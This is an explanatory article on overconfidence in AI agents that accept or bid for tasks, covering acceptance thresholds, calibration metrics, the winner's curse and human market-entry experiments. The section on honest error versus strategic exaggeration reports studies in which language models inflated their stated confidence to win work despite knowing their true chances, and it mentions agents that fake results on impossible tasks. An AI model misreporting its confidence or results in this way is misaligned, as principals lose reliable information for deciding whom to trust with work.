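# Overconfident AI Agents and the Choice of Which Tasks to Take On

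## How an agent decides whether to take a task

An AI agent is a language model, together with its tools and the software around it, that carries out a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, checks the results and tries again. An agent that may accept, decline or bid for work has to judge before it starts whether it will succeed. People make the same judgement when they enter a competition or open a restaurant, and psychologists and economists have studied overconfidence in such judgements for decades. Research on overconfidence in language models is much newer. An agent that overestimates its chances takes on work it should have left to someone else, and whoever wanted the work done gets a failed attempt.

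*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who wants to know how likely a coding agent is to fix an error in an authentication service before she gives it the job. The estimate is 72%, because the issue is well defined and the fix follows patterns already in the code. Some invented payment terms can turn this estimate into a decision. The engineer pays the agent's owner $100 for a repair that passes the tests and charges the owner $60 for one that fails, because someone then has to clean up. Either way, the attempt costs the owner $20 in computing. The agent must accept or decline the job before it writes any code.

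The engineer is the principal, meaning the person, firm or agent that wants a task done and chooses who does it. If several agents can accept, decline or bid for the repair, and payment depends on the result, the arrangement is a task market. Researchers have built small ones, including *Diagon* (2026), a test market for AI agents. Each agent posts tasks that it is not allowed to do itself, and the others submit sealed bids, each with a price and a written proposal. The winner plans the work and instructs a temporary worker to carry it out. This is a short delegation chain, in which one agent passes part of its task to another, which may pass it on again. In a longer chain, each later agent faces the same choice as the coding agent.

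### The acceptance rule

Write R for the reward on success, L for the loss on failure, c for the cost of trying and p for the probability of success. The agent collects R with probability p, loses L with probability 1 − p, and pays c in both cases, so its expected profit is

pR − (1 − p)L − c.

This is positive exactly when

p > (L + c)/(R + L).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of success at which taking the task pays. For the repair job it is (60 + 20)/(100 + 60), or 50%, so an agent that puts its chances at 72% should accept. (If other work is waiting, the profit forgone there belongs in c.)

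An exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one has L = 0 and c = 0, so the threshold is zero and a candidate should answer every question, even by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models work this way. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, with t stated in the instructions. With R = 1, L = t/(1 − t) and c = 0, the threshold is t. If the penalty is one point, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, and if it is nine points, the chance must be above 90%.

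Suppose the coding agent overestimates its chance of success by 20 percentage points on every job. Under the repair terms, a job with a true success probability of p is worth 160p − 80 dollars on average. If the true probability is 40%, the agent estimates 60% and accepts the job, expecting to earn $16, but on average it loses $16. Accepting tasks whose true probability of success is below the acceptance threshold is called over-acceptance. If the true probability is 75%, the agent estimates 95% and expects $72 per job but earns $40 on average. It would have accepted these jobs with an accurate forecast too, so the error loses it no money. If the true probability is 10%, the agent estimates 30% and rightly declines the job.

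So the error only loses money on jobs within 20 points below the threshold. If the jobs offered are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, an accurate agent earns $20 per job offered and the overestimating one earns $16.80. If the error doubles to 40 points, the agent earns only $7.20, because it takes twice as many bad jobs and they are on average twice as bad. The cost of overestimation therefore depends on both the size of the error and where the agent's jobs lie relative to the threshold.

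Where agents name their own price, the same inequality solved for R gives the breakeven bid, the lowest payment on success at which an agent expects not to lose, given its own beliefs:

R = (c + L(1 − p))/p.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) computes bids from this formula. It showed six language models 93 real repair jobs from the code-hosting site GitHub and asked each model, before any attempt, to estimate its probability of success and the number of tokens (units of text) it would use. On the terms above, an agent with a true 50% chance of success needs $100 to break even. If it believes its chance is 70%, it will accept about $54 and undercut accurate rivals. This leads to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder tends to be the one with the most overoptimistic estimate. Underestimating costs can do similar harm. An agent that expects to spend $5 on the repair rather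 than $20 will take the job at a 41% chance of success instead of requiring 50%. All six models in MarketBench used more tokens on average than they had forecast.

### Whether models follow the rule

The rule says what an agent should do with its estimate. A language model could in principle state a probability and then ignore it.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, checked this with coding contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. For each model at each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the stated probability of success that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. This single cut-off reproduced nearly all the decisions. The models were also risk averse, in that they required better odds than the 50% at which a contract breaks even. Their poor decisions came from overestimating their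 chances of success, though they used those estimates fairly sensibly.

The models gave their probability and their decision in the same short reply, so a model that had just written "80%" may have written "yes" partly for consistency. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by first measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, then offering that option in a separate run. Confidence in the first run predicted which models abstained on which questions, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the other factors tested. The researchers also altered the internal activity associated with high or low confidence in one model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. These results are good evidence that models use a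 confidence threshold, though the experiments tested factual questions and not long tasks.

The link looks weaker on long tasks. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, gave an agent 64 terminal tasks that were impossible or underspecified, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but it also refrained from faking a result, formally gave up the task and stated the right reason in only 26. Sloppy reporting explains some of that gap, but reluctance to refuse may explain a good part of it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect such reluctance on general grounds, because training agents to follow instructions and please users makes them slow to challenge or reject a request. Such an agent accepts too many tasks even when its p is accurate.

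### Three kinds of overconfidence

"Overconfident" covers several different mistakes. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three.

- Overestimation is believing one's own performance or chance of success to be higher than it is. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right and got three has overestimated his score.
- Overplacement is believing oneself better relative to others than one is. A student who thinks her score the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
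- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. People who give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile turn out to be right less than half the time.

Overestimation is the form of overconfidence that matters when an agent decides whether to accept a single task, such as a repair that will either pass the tests or fail. Overplacement doesn't affect this choice, because the formula doesn't include anyone else's skill. Overprecision isn't a separate error here because, as Moore and Healy note, being too sure of success on a single item is both overestimation and overprecision. The two errors can be distinguished when the agent forecasts a quantity, such as its token bill, and gives too narrow a range.

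In a contest where only the best entry earns the reward, p is instead the chance of beating the others, so overplacement can ruin an agent even if it knows its own ability perfectly well. Cain, Moore and Haran make this argument about new businesses, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?* recounts: being able to make a hamburger does not make a burger restaurant succeed if the competition makes better ones. In a bidding market that pays by result, rival bids determine who gets the job, but the winner's profit depends on its own chance of completing it, so the harm still comes from overestimation.

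Overestimating one's own performance and overplacing oneself relative to others tend to move in opposite directions as tasks get harder. Moore and Healy had 82 participants take 18 ten-question quizzes and paid them for accurate guesses about their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 on average and believed they had scored 1.50, yet they underplaced themselves against the other person by 1.36 points. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores slightly and overplaced themselves by about half a point.

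Moore and Healy explain how people misjudge their performance by pointing to limited information rather than vanity. Suppose someone expects both herself and another person to score 5 on a quiz, and the quiz turns out to be very hard. She has only a rough sense of how badly she did, so she lowers her estimate of her own score part of the way, say to 2 when the truth is 1. She knows even less about how the other person did, so she lowers that estimate less, say to 3. She has now overestimated her own score and also concluded that she is worse than average. Whether AI agents behave this way is an open question, since their prior expectations come from training. If they did, an agent would accept hard jobs too often when a principal offered them to it alone at a fixed price, and too few agents would enter when the principal ran a contest instead.

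### Calibration and discrimination

The patch in Kaddour and colleagues' example failed, but that alone does not make 72% a bad estimate, because tasks with a true 72% chance of success fail 28% of the time. Estimates have to be judged over many tasks, for both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance succeed. It discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail.

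An agent can have either without the other. In the invented example below, three agents face the same ten repair jobs. Each agent would complete the first five and fail the rest.

| | Result | Constant agent | Inflated agent | Graded agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs 1–4 | success | 50% | 95% | 80% |
| Job 5 | success | 50% | 95% | 20% |
| Job 6 | failure | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Jobs 7–10 | failure | 50% | 75% | 20% |
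| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Profit at a 50% threshold | | $0 | $0 | $240 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Expected calibration error groups similar forecasts, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher probability than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC measures only discrimination, expected calibration error measures only calibration,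 and the Brier score combines both.

The inflated agent has the best information of the three but makes no money. It gives even its hopeless jobs a 75% chance of success, which is above the threshold, so it takes all ten jobs, gaining $80 on five and losing $80 on the other five. A principal with the agent's past record could learn that a 75% forecast means the job will fail, and the same agent would then earn $400. A past record wouldn't help in this way with the constant agent, whose forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between jobs. Kumaran and colleagues note more generally that rescaling confidence improves calibration but leaves the ranking of the forecasts, and hence AUROC, unchanged.

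A reported improvement in an agent's estimates may reflect lower confidence overall rather than better discrimination between success and failure. Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs in a patch before estimating whether it worked. Estimates from GPT-5.2-Codex fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, a nearly uniform drop that does not help distinguish the two. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on broken ones, which looks like better discrimination, but with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

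### Honest error and strategic exaggeration

All of this assumes that the probability an agent reports is the one it acts on. But a principal who picks agents by their reported confidence gives them a reason to report more confidence than they have. This is called strategic exaggeration, and to the principal it can look just like an honest overestimate.

The cleanest way to distinguish honest error from strategic exaggeration is to give the agent its true probability of being right and see what confidence it reports. *The Confidence Game* (2026) does this by giving a language model that probability for each task, then having it choose whether to signal high or low confidence to a user. The model still signalled high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true probability was low. Honest error cannot explain this, because the model had been given the correct probability. In *Strategic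 Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models also inflated their confidence when the reports determined who got the allocation. The inflation shrank substantially when the models had help computing their payoffs under rules designed to reward honesty, so some of it was probably a failure to work out which report had the highest payoff.

Unlike honest error, exaggeration also depends on the terms. An agent that knows its chance on the repair job is 40% gains nothing by claiming 90%, since winning the job would cost it $16 on average. If the engineer absorbs the $60 loss and the $20 of computing, the same claim earns the agent $40 on average. An agent that sincerely believes its chance is 90% accepts the job on either set of terms. Proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its actual belief, can therefore remove the motive to exaggerate, but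 an agent with a mistaken belief will still report it.

Outside the laboratory, nobody can tell an agent its true probability of success. Economists often infer beliefs from choices instead of asking, because people may not report their beliefs truthfully. But Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa (2020) warn in *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* that choices also reflect attitudes to risk and guesses about what others will do. For example, the models that Barkan and colleagues tested turned down contracts that were profitable on average by the models' own estimates. Anyone who inferred the models' beliefs only from the contracts they accepted would have underestimated their overconfidence.

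## Why selection by confidence favours the overconfident

A principal could assign every task itself and ignore what agents believe about their own chances of success. The argument for letting agents choose is that they may know something about a particular task that the principal doesn't. Fradkin and Krishnan make this argument with a small model, which they offer as an aid to intuition, not a full account of a market.

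### The case for letting agents choose

The model has two agents, a strong one that is expensive to run and a weaker one that is cheap. An agent's fit with a task is its general ability plus a random element specific to that task, and the agent succeeds if its fit at least equals the task's difficulty. The cheap agent therefore sometimes succeeds where the strong one would fail.

A principal that can't see the random element has three simple options: always use the strong agent, always use the cheap one, or run both and keep whichever result works. In the market version, each agent sees its own random element before bidding, so it knows whether it can do the task. The principal pays only for success. Agents that can do the task bid their cost, the others stay out, and the lowest bid wins.

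In the invented example below, a completed task is worth $10, the strong agent costs $3 to run, and the cheap agent costs $1. The entries show the value of the result minus the running costs.

| Who can do the task | Share of tasks | Always strong | Always cheap | Run both | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 50% | $7 | $9 | $6 | $9 |
| Only the strong one | 30% | $7 | −$1 | $6 | $7 |
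| Only the cheap one | 10% | −$3 | $9 | $6 | $9 |
| Neither | 10% | −$3 | −$1 | −$4 | $0 |
| Average | | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $7.50 |

Fradkin and Krishnan show in Proposition 1 that if a completed task is worth more than either agent's cost, the market does at least as well as each of the three fixed rules. It does strictly better than a fixed rule if there is any chance that the rule picks the wrong agent, pays for a redundant one or pays for a hopeless attempt. The proof follows directly from the table, because the market does at least as well in every row.

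The proposition assumes that agents know exactly which tasks they can do. Fradkin and Krishnan say that in practice an agent's self-assessment only has to add something to what the principal already knows. They give two reasons why it could do so even if a principal can test all of the few leading models. Nobody can fully predict a model's performance on a given task from its general record, and an agent also includes tools, software and stored information that its owner may control. The second reason seems stronger, because better testing of models wouldn't remove the owner's advantage.

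But the result in this model also depends heavily on how accurately the cheap agent judges its own ability. If it wrongly believes that it can do every task, it bids $1 each time and undercuts the strong agent. The market then does no better than always using the cheap agent, and the average falls from $7.50 to $5. If the cheap agent makes the opposite mistake and never bids, the strong agent takes every task it can do and the average is $5.60. If the strong agent is the overconfident one, the average falls only to $7.20, because it wins just the tasks that the cheap agent has declined.

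### How an inflated belief wins an auction

Most agents can't be certain of success or failure, so they need the breakeven bid from the previous section:

breakeven bid = (cost + penalty × (1 − p))/p.

For example, two agents might each pay $0.10 per attempt and a $2 penalty for failure, the penalty Fradkin and Krishnan use. Agent A has a true success rate of 60% but believes it is 90%, so it bids (0.10 + 0.20)/0.90, or $0.33. Agent B has a true success rate of 80% and knows it, so it bids (0.10 + 0.40)/0.80, or $0.625.

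The lowest bid wins, and the winner receives the second-lowest bid if it succeeds. Under this second-price rule, an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it receives, so it has no reason to bid anything other than its breakeven figure. The rule removes the motive to exaggerate, but it does not correct honest errors in an agent's estimate of that figure.

A wins and is paid B's bid of $0.625 for each success. It expects to earn about $0.26 per task, but it actually averages 0.6 × 0.625 − 0.4 × 2 − 0.10, a loss of about $0.53. The buyer gets a 60% success rate when B would have provided 80%. If A had known its true chances, it would have bid $1.50 and B would have won.

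The buyer may not mind A's overconfidence if it receives the penalties, because it then collects $0.80 per task from A's failures and pays only $0.375 per task for A's successes. If A's confidence were accurate, the buyer would hire B and pay a net $0.80 per task. It would prefer hiring B only if a success were worth at least $6.13 more to it than a failure.

When all bidders have the same cost and penalty, the winner's average profit simplifies to

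(cost + penalty) × (p/q − 1),

where p is the winner's true chance of success and q is the chance that the runner-up believes it has. The winner's own belief doesn't appear, because it only determines who wins. An agent with a true chance of 10% would also beat B if it believed its chance was 81%. The runner-up's belief sets the price and hence the winner's acceptance threshold, so A needed a true chance of at least 80% to break even.

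Overestimation also lowers bids most on hard tasks. An agent that believes its chance of success is 90% when it is 70% bids $0.33 instead of $1.00. One that believes its chance is 60% when it is 40% bids $1.50 instead of $3.25. Hard tasks are also where participants in Moore and Healy's quizzes overestimated themselves.

This assumes that agents act on their beliefs, and the models that Barkan and colleagues tested largely did. In a trial by Fradkin and Krishnan, an overconfident model crowded out better-suited ones. In *Agora* (2026), a test of auctions among language models, uncalibrated bidding performed 4% worse than a single model on one set of visual problems.

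### The winner's curse

Overconfident agents can win auctions even when agents as a group are not overconfident. Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield first described the problem in 1971, as Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land, and each relies on its own experts' estimate of what the oil is worth. The estimates may be right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the value and will either lose money or earn less than it expected.

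Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, demonstrated this by auctioning jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, to business students. The students underestimated the jars' value, at $5.13 on average, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. A few extremely high bids raised that average considerably, but winners lost money in more than half of the 48 auctions.

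The same thing can happen to agents bidding for tasks. Suppose every agent succeeds 70% of the time, and each independently estimates its own success rate at 60%, 70% or 80% with equal probability. With the same cost and penalty as before, the results depend on how many agents bid.

| Agents bidding | Auctions in which the winner over-accepts | Winner's average profit per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | $0.17 |
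| 4 | 41% | −$0.07 |
| 10 | 90% | −$0.24 |

The winner accepts a task it should decline whenever the runner-up's estimate is 80%, because the price is then too low for an agent with a 70% chance of success. With two bidders, this happens only if both estimate 80%, but with ten, at least two usually do.

A bidder wins mostly when it has overestimated the value, so it can protect itself by lowering its estimate. In *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, Kagel and Levin (2001) calculate how large the correction must be in their laboratory auctions, where each bidder's estimate falls within a known distance of the true value. To avoid losing money on average, each of n bidders must subtract (n − 1)/(n + 1) of that distance from its estimate, which is 60% with four bidders and 75% with seven. Their participants, who had already taken part in at least one such experiment, instead bid more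 aggressively in larger groups. They made an average profit of $4.32 per auction in groups of three or four and an average loss of $0.54 in groups of six or seven.

The winner's curse can arise even when bidders' values differ. Oil rights are worth roughly the same to every company, but agents differ in their chances of completing a task. In *Simple Auctions*, Compte and Postlewaite (2013) model bidders whose values are partly specific to them and whose estimates of those values are noisy. The more optimistic bidders still tend to win. In one example, as the number of bidders grows, the expected error of a bidder who only just wins approaches the largest error possible.

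An agent can be right on average and still suffer because it isn't calibrated. In the example above, the errors cancel out, but an agent that estimates 80% succeeds only 70% of the time. A calibrated agent with no better information would estimate 70% every time and break even. But calibration doesn't fully protect an agent if all the agents are judging the same unknown difficulty. Winning then means that the other agents thought the task looked harder, which is a reason for the winner to lower its estimate.

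People may be less vulnerable to the winner's curse when they bid on chances of success. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), participants bid much less when unsure of a probability than when unsure of a value, although theory predicts equivalent bids. An agent whose software calculates its bids from a stated probability may not show the same caution.

Principals face a similar problem even without an auction. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect that option to fall short of its estimate, even if all the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a principal asks several equally good agents to estimate their chances of success, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of three estimates will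 be about 8.5 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 15 points too high.

### What failures reveal about confidence

If selection alone can produce disappointed winners, a high failure rate doesn't show that the people or agents who entered a market were overconfident to begin with. Hogarth and Karelaia (2012) make this argument about new businesses in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*.

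In their model, an entrepreneur succeeds if her true skill exceeds a threshold, but she sees only a noisy estimate of it. She enters if the estimate is above the cut-off at which her expected profit is zero. Because of the noise, some people with too little skill enter and fail, while some with enough skill stay out. Observers see the failures but not the successes that those who stayed out would have had. Making everyone less confident reduces the number of entrants, but as long as the estimates are noisy, some unskilled people will still enter.

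The cut-off has no simple formula, so Hogarth and Karelaia solved for it numerically and simulated 50,000 populations of 100 potential entrepreneurs. They set the correlation between estimated and true skill at 0.5. In a large market, where 69% of people had enough skill to succeed, 23.5% of entrants failed even though the population's estimates were unbiased. When they lowered the average estimate by 0.9 standard deviations, making the population strongly underconfident, 15.3% of entrants still failed. In a small market, where only 16% had enough skill, 22.4% of entrants in the underconfident population failed.

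That population was underconfident on average, but 18% of its members overestimated their skill. These people accounted for 92% of the failures in the large market and all of them in the small one. So although most people who failed had been overconfident on that occasion, it would be wrong to conclude that entrepreneurs in general are overconfident.

Hogarth and Karelaia apply the argument to an experiment by Camerer and Lovallo, in which more people entered a market when their rank depended on skill than when it was random. Someone with a rough idea of her own skill may have good reason to enter a small market that she would avoid if the ranks were random, so the higher entry rate doesn't prove overconfidence.

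Their term "excess entry" is broad, however, because it covers every entrant who fails. In the unbiased simulations, people allow for the noise in their estimates and enter only when they expect to profit, so entrants make money on average even though some fail. An average loss among entrants is better evidence of a mistake, though the mistake could be neglect of the winner's curse rather than a general bias.

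An agent's record has the same limitation if it contains only tasks the agent accepted. In the small market, entrants from the unbiased population overestimated their skill by 1.3 standard deviations on average, and even those who succeeded overestimated it by 0.8. To find out whether an agent is overconfident in general, a principal has to collect its estimates for all the tasks on offer and have it attempt some it would have declined.

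The simulations also suggest that lowering an agent's confidence works less well than improving its judgement. In the large market, strong underconfidence reduced the failure rate from 23.5% to 15.3%, but it raised the share of people staying out who would have succeeded from 42% to 56%. When Hogarth and Karelaia instead raised the correlation between estimated and true skill from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate fell to 4% and the share of missed successes fell to 34%.

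### When losses drive out overconfident bidders

If agent A's owner has $10 to spend, losing $0.53 per task will use it up in about 19 tasks. How soon A must stop depends on the penalty for failure. With no penalty, B would bid $0.125 and A would still win, but A would lose only 2.5 cents per task, so the same $10 would last 400 tasks. If the principal also paid for the computing, as the operator did in Fradkin and Krishnan's trial, A would lose nothing by failing and could continue indefinitely.

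Laboratory auctions show that losses remove some bad bidders. In one set of auctions that Kagel and Levin describe, 40% of inexperienced participants went bankrupt. Experienced bidders usually made money, but this could be because they had learned or because the worst bidders had left. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, separated these explanations by varying participants' starting cash and their incentives to return for a second session a week later. They found that participants learned substantially during the first session, even those who began badly. Most of the improvement between sessions came from better bidders being more likely to return.

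Both processes may be weaker for AI agents. When one owner goes bankrupt, another can enter the market with the same model and the same inflated beliefs. A model also doesn't learn from its losses unless someone retrains it or gives it a record of them.

Owners who can walk away from their debts have another reason to overbid, since they keep the profits and escape the largest losses. Economists once proposed this as an explanation for the winner's curse in the laboratory. Kagel and Levin reject that explanation because nearly all of their participants had enough cash at stake to make overbidding unprofitable, and because other researchers found the same overbidding after almost eliminating bankruptcies. Overbidding for this reason remains a risk in a task market where an owner can abandon an account and open another, and performance bonds are one response.

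Feedback also has to reach whoever sets the bids. Kagel and Levin note that oil company staff often change jobs before anyone knows whether a lease was profitable. They also repeat a story from a geologist at a large oil company, where the bidding department began to discount the geologists' estimates and the company stopped winning leases. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates. An owner who corrects an agent's forecasts could face a similar problem if the agent's training rewards it for winning work.

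Some overconfident agents never make a loss. An agent that has an 80% chance of success but believes it has a 95% chance earns $0.30 per task against an accurate rival with a 70% chance, the same as it would earn with an accurate belief. In Fradkin and Krishnan's simulated auctions, the most overconfident model earned the largest profit.

Accurate bidders may even leave the market before overconfident ones. B wins nothing while A is in the market, and if B's owner has to pay to keep it available, B could run out of money before A does.

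## Laboratory experiments on people entering contests and markets

Failures in a real market can't show whether entrants were overconfident, partly because nobody sees how the people who stayed out would have done. In a laboratory, an experimenter can test everyone, whether or not they enter, and can change what determines success while keeping the people and the payoffs the same.

### Camerer and Lovallo's market game

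The best-known experiment of this kind is in Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Each session has 12 to 16 participants, who start every round with $10. The experimenter announces the market's capacity, c, which is 2, 4, 6 or 8, and everyone decides at the same time whether to enter. Those who stay out keep their $10. The top c entrants share $50, with higher ranks getting more, and every other entrant loses $10. If c is 4, the top four entrants earn $20, $15, $10 and $5.

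In *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Danková and Servátka (2019) ranked participants by chance in half of the 24 rounds and by skill in the other half. The skill test was brain teasers in the first two sessions and a trivia quiz on sports and current events in the other six. Participants learned their ranks only after the last round, so they couldn't correct a mistaken view of their own ability during the experiment.

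If E people enter and E is at least c, their combined profit is

50 − 10(E − c).

Total industry profit falls to zero when the number of entrants exceeds the market's capacity, c, by five. When chance sets the ranks, every entrant has the same expected profit, so entering is profitable on average as long as fewer than c + 5 people enter.

Camerer and Lovallo found that industry profit averaged $16.87 per round when entrants were ranked by chance and −$1.56 when they were ranked by skill. These averages imply about 3.3 entrants above capacity in the first case and 5.2 in the second. The same people made both sets of decisions, so a general taste for gambling can't explain the difference.

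Participants might still have entered because they expected fewer rivals than they got. To test this, Camerer and Lovallo asked everyone to forecast the number of entrants in each round, then calculated the average profit per entrant that each forecast implied. Suppose the capacity is 4 and a participant expects ten people to enter, including herself. The entrants would then lose $10 in total, an average of $1 each. If she enters anyway, she presumably expects to rank higher than most of them. When ranks depended on skill, many participants entered expecting to make a profit themselves while the other entrants lost money on average. Camerer and Lovallo concluded that the extra entry came mainly from overconfidence about relative skill, not from underestimating the number of entrants.

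In four of the eight sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told recruits in advance that their pay would depend partly on how well they did at sports and current events trivia. In these sessions, average profit fell by about $27, from $13.96 when ranks were random to −$13.13 when ranks depended on skill. With ordinary recruits, it fell by about $9, from $19.79 to $10.83. Camerer and Lovallo attribute the difference to reference group neglect, which means that people fail to allow for their rivals having selected themselves too. Someone who beats most of her friends at sports trivia should expect an ordinary result against people who volunteered because they are good at it.

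Hogarth and Karelaia's point that extra entry needn't be a mistake fits the ordinary recruits, who entered more often when skill counted but still made money on average. The self-selected recruits lost money, which is much harder to explain without a mistake. The experiment's best evidence of overconfidence therefore comes from four sessions of at most 16 people each.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

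Six of the eight original sessions, including all those with self-selected recruits, contained only men. Danková and Servátka ran the game twice more with equal numbers of men and women overall. The first experiment, with 118 people in New Zealand, kept close to the original design but used mazes instead of brain teasers. The second, with 112 people in the Czech Republic, ranked participants by how many sums they added correctly, a task on which men and women do about equally well. The table shows average industry profit per round.

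| Experiment | Recruits | Ranks by chance | Ranks by skill | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo | Ordinary | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| | Told that skill would count | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |
| Danková and Servátka, New Zealand | Ordinary | NZ$25.21 | NZ$23.75 | NZ$1.46 |
| | Told that skill would count | NZ$33.33 | NZ$28.54 | NZ$4.79 |
| Danková and Servátka, Czech Republic | Ordinary | 260 Kč | 210 Kč | 50 Kč |
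| | Told that skill would count | 210 Kč | 204 Kč | 6 Kč |

Profit was lower with skill-based ranks in both replications, as in the original. Across all sessions, the fall was 37% of the prize money in the original but only about 6% in each replication. The falls in the replications could easily be chance (p = 0.19 both times). The six quiz sessions in New Zealand came closest to confirming the original result (p = 0.084). Neither replication found that self-selection significantly increased the fall.

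In New Zealand, self-selection reduced entry. Women whose invitation mentioned skill entered 27% of the time, compared with 43% for other women, while men's entry rate barely changed. Danková and Servátka consider the women's caution rational because they did worse on the quiz than the men in the same sessions.

Despite the paper's title, it isn't clear that the inclusion of women explains the different results. If women had masked an effect that exists among men, the men in the replications should have responded more strongly to skill ranks than the women did, and neither experiment found this. Danková and Servátka mention other possible reasons, such as the different countries, the two decades between the studies and small differences in recruitment. The test of reference group neglect may also have been weak, because in both replications the recruits who knew that skill would count performed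 no better than the others and so did not face unusually strong rivals.

The replications support one part of the original account, that miscounting rivals is not why people enter. In skill rounds, New Zealand participants forecast 6.23 entrants on average, and 6.26 entered. Czech participants forecast 7.31, and 7.53 entered. But the main result, that people enter too often when they bet on their own skill, looks fragile as a general claim.

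### Easy contests and hard ones

Whether too many people enter also depends on how hard the task is. In *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, Moore and Cain (2007) ran market games with easy and hard tests of skill and found excess entry only with the easy ones. In an experiment reported in *What Competition?* (2007), Moore, Oesch and Zietsma similarly found that too many people entered when an industry looked easy to compete in and too few when it looked hard, as Collins recounts in *Overconfidence*.

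Moore and Healy's explanation for their quiz results also applies here. People underestimate themselves a little and others more after an easy test, so most believe they have an advantage, while most believe they are at a disadvantage after a hard one.

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tested which of these beliefs determines entry. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard quiz and had them choose which one to compete on, in groups of 40. The prize was $90 in one contest and $45 in the other. The lowest-ranked entrant in each contest received one lottery ticket for the prize, the next-lowest received two, and so on.

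When the easy quiz had the larger prize, $90, 70% of participants chose it, and 64% still chose it when it had the smaller prize. If people had responded sensibly to the prizes, about two thirds would have chosen the $90 contest, whichever quiz it used. When the easy quiz had the smaller prize, the average entrant could expect to win $1.76 in the easy contest and $6.21 in the hard one. Participants partly foresaw the crowding, expecting 59% of people to choose the easy quiz when 67% did.

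In a second experiment with another 160 people, participants could also skip both contests and take a 10% chance of winning $15. The easy contest was just as popular as before. The table shows average scores out of ten on the hard quiz and people's beliefs about them.

| Choice | Share of people | Actual score | Believed own score | Believed average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contest | 64% | 1.87 | 3.93 | 4.42 |
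| Hard contest | 21% | 2.30 | 5.32 | 5.08 |
| Neither | 15% | 1.21 | 3.37 | 4.61 |

All three groups greatly overestimated their scores on the hard quiz, but only those who chose to compete on it believed they were above average. How people thought they compared with others predicted which contest they entered, but how well they thought they had scored did not. The first experiment showed the same pattern less clearly. Hard tasks make most people feel worse than average, but the people who feel that way stay out of difficult industries, which also explains how the entrepreneurs in those industries can be confident.

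The people who entered the hard contest were right to think they were better than average. They overestimated their scores, believing on average that they had scored 5.32 when they had scored 2.30, but this did them little harm because the prize depended on rank. If the contest had instead paid them for getting at least five answers right and fined them for getting fewer, the same mistake would have lost them money. A task market that pays for completed work is closer to that kind of contest, so the finding that too few people enter hard contests gives little reason to expect AI agents to avoid hard jobs.

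Researchers disagree about why people enter crowded contests. *What Competition?* reports that company founders, professionals who had considered founding a company and participants in the experiment all decided mainly by judging their own competence and paid little attention to the competition. Cain and colleagues tried to correct this neglect by making half the participants in their second experiment estimate others' scores and choices before deciding. This made little difference, as 65% of those participants entered the easy contest, compared with 64% of the rest. Cain and colleagues suggest that people do think about their rivals but wrongly believe they are better than them.

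Still, participants in the first experiment who mentioned how many competitors they expected when asked to explain their decision had picked the contest with the higher expected winnings 72% of the time, compared with 44% for everyone else. They may simply have been more careful. Accurate information seems to help more than a prompt to think. Moore and Small (2007) found that people made smaller errors in comparing themselves with others when they were told accurately how the others had performed.

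The explanation of how people judge themselves on easy tasks is also disputed. IESE Insight summarises a study in which people who wrongly thought they were better than others had mostly overestimated their own performance. In Cain and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people underestimated their own scores on the easy quiz by more than a point.

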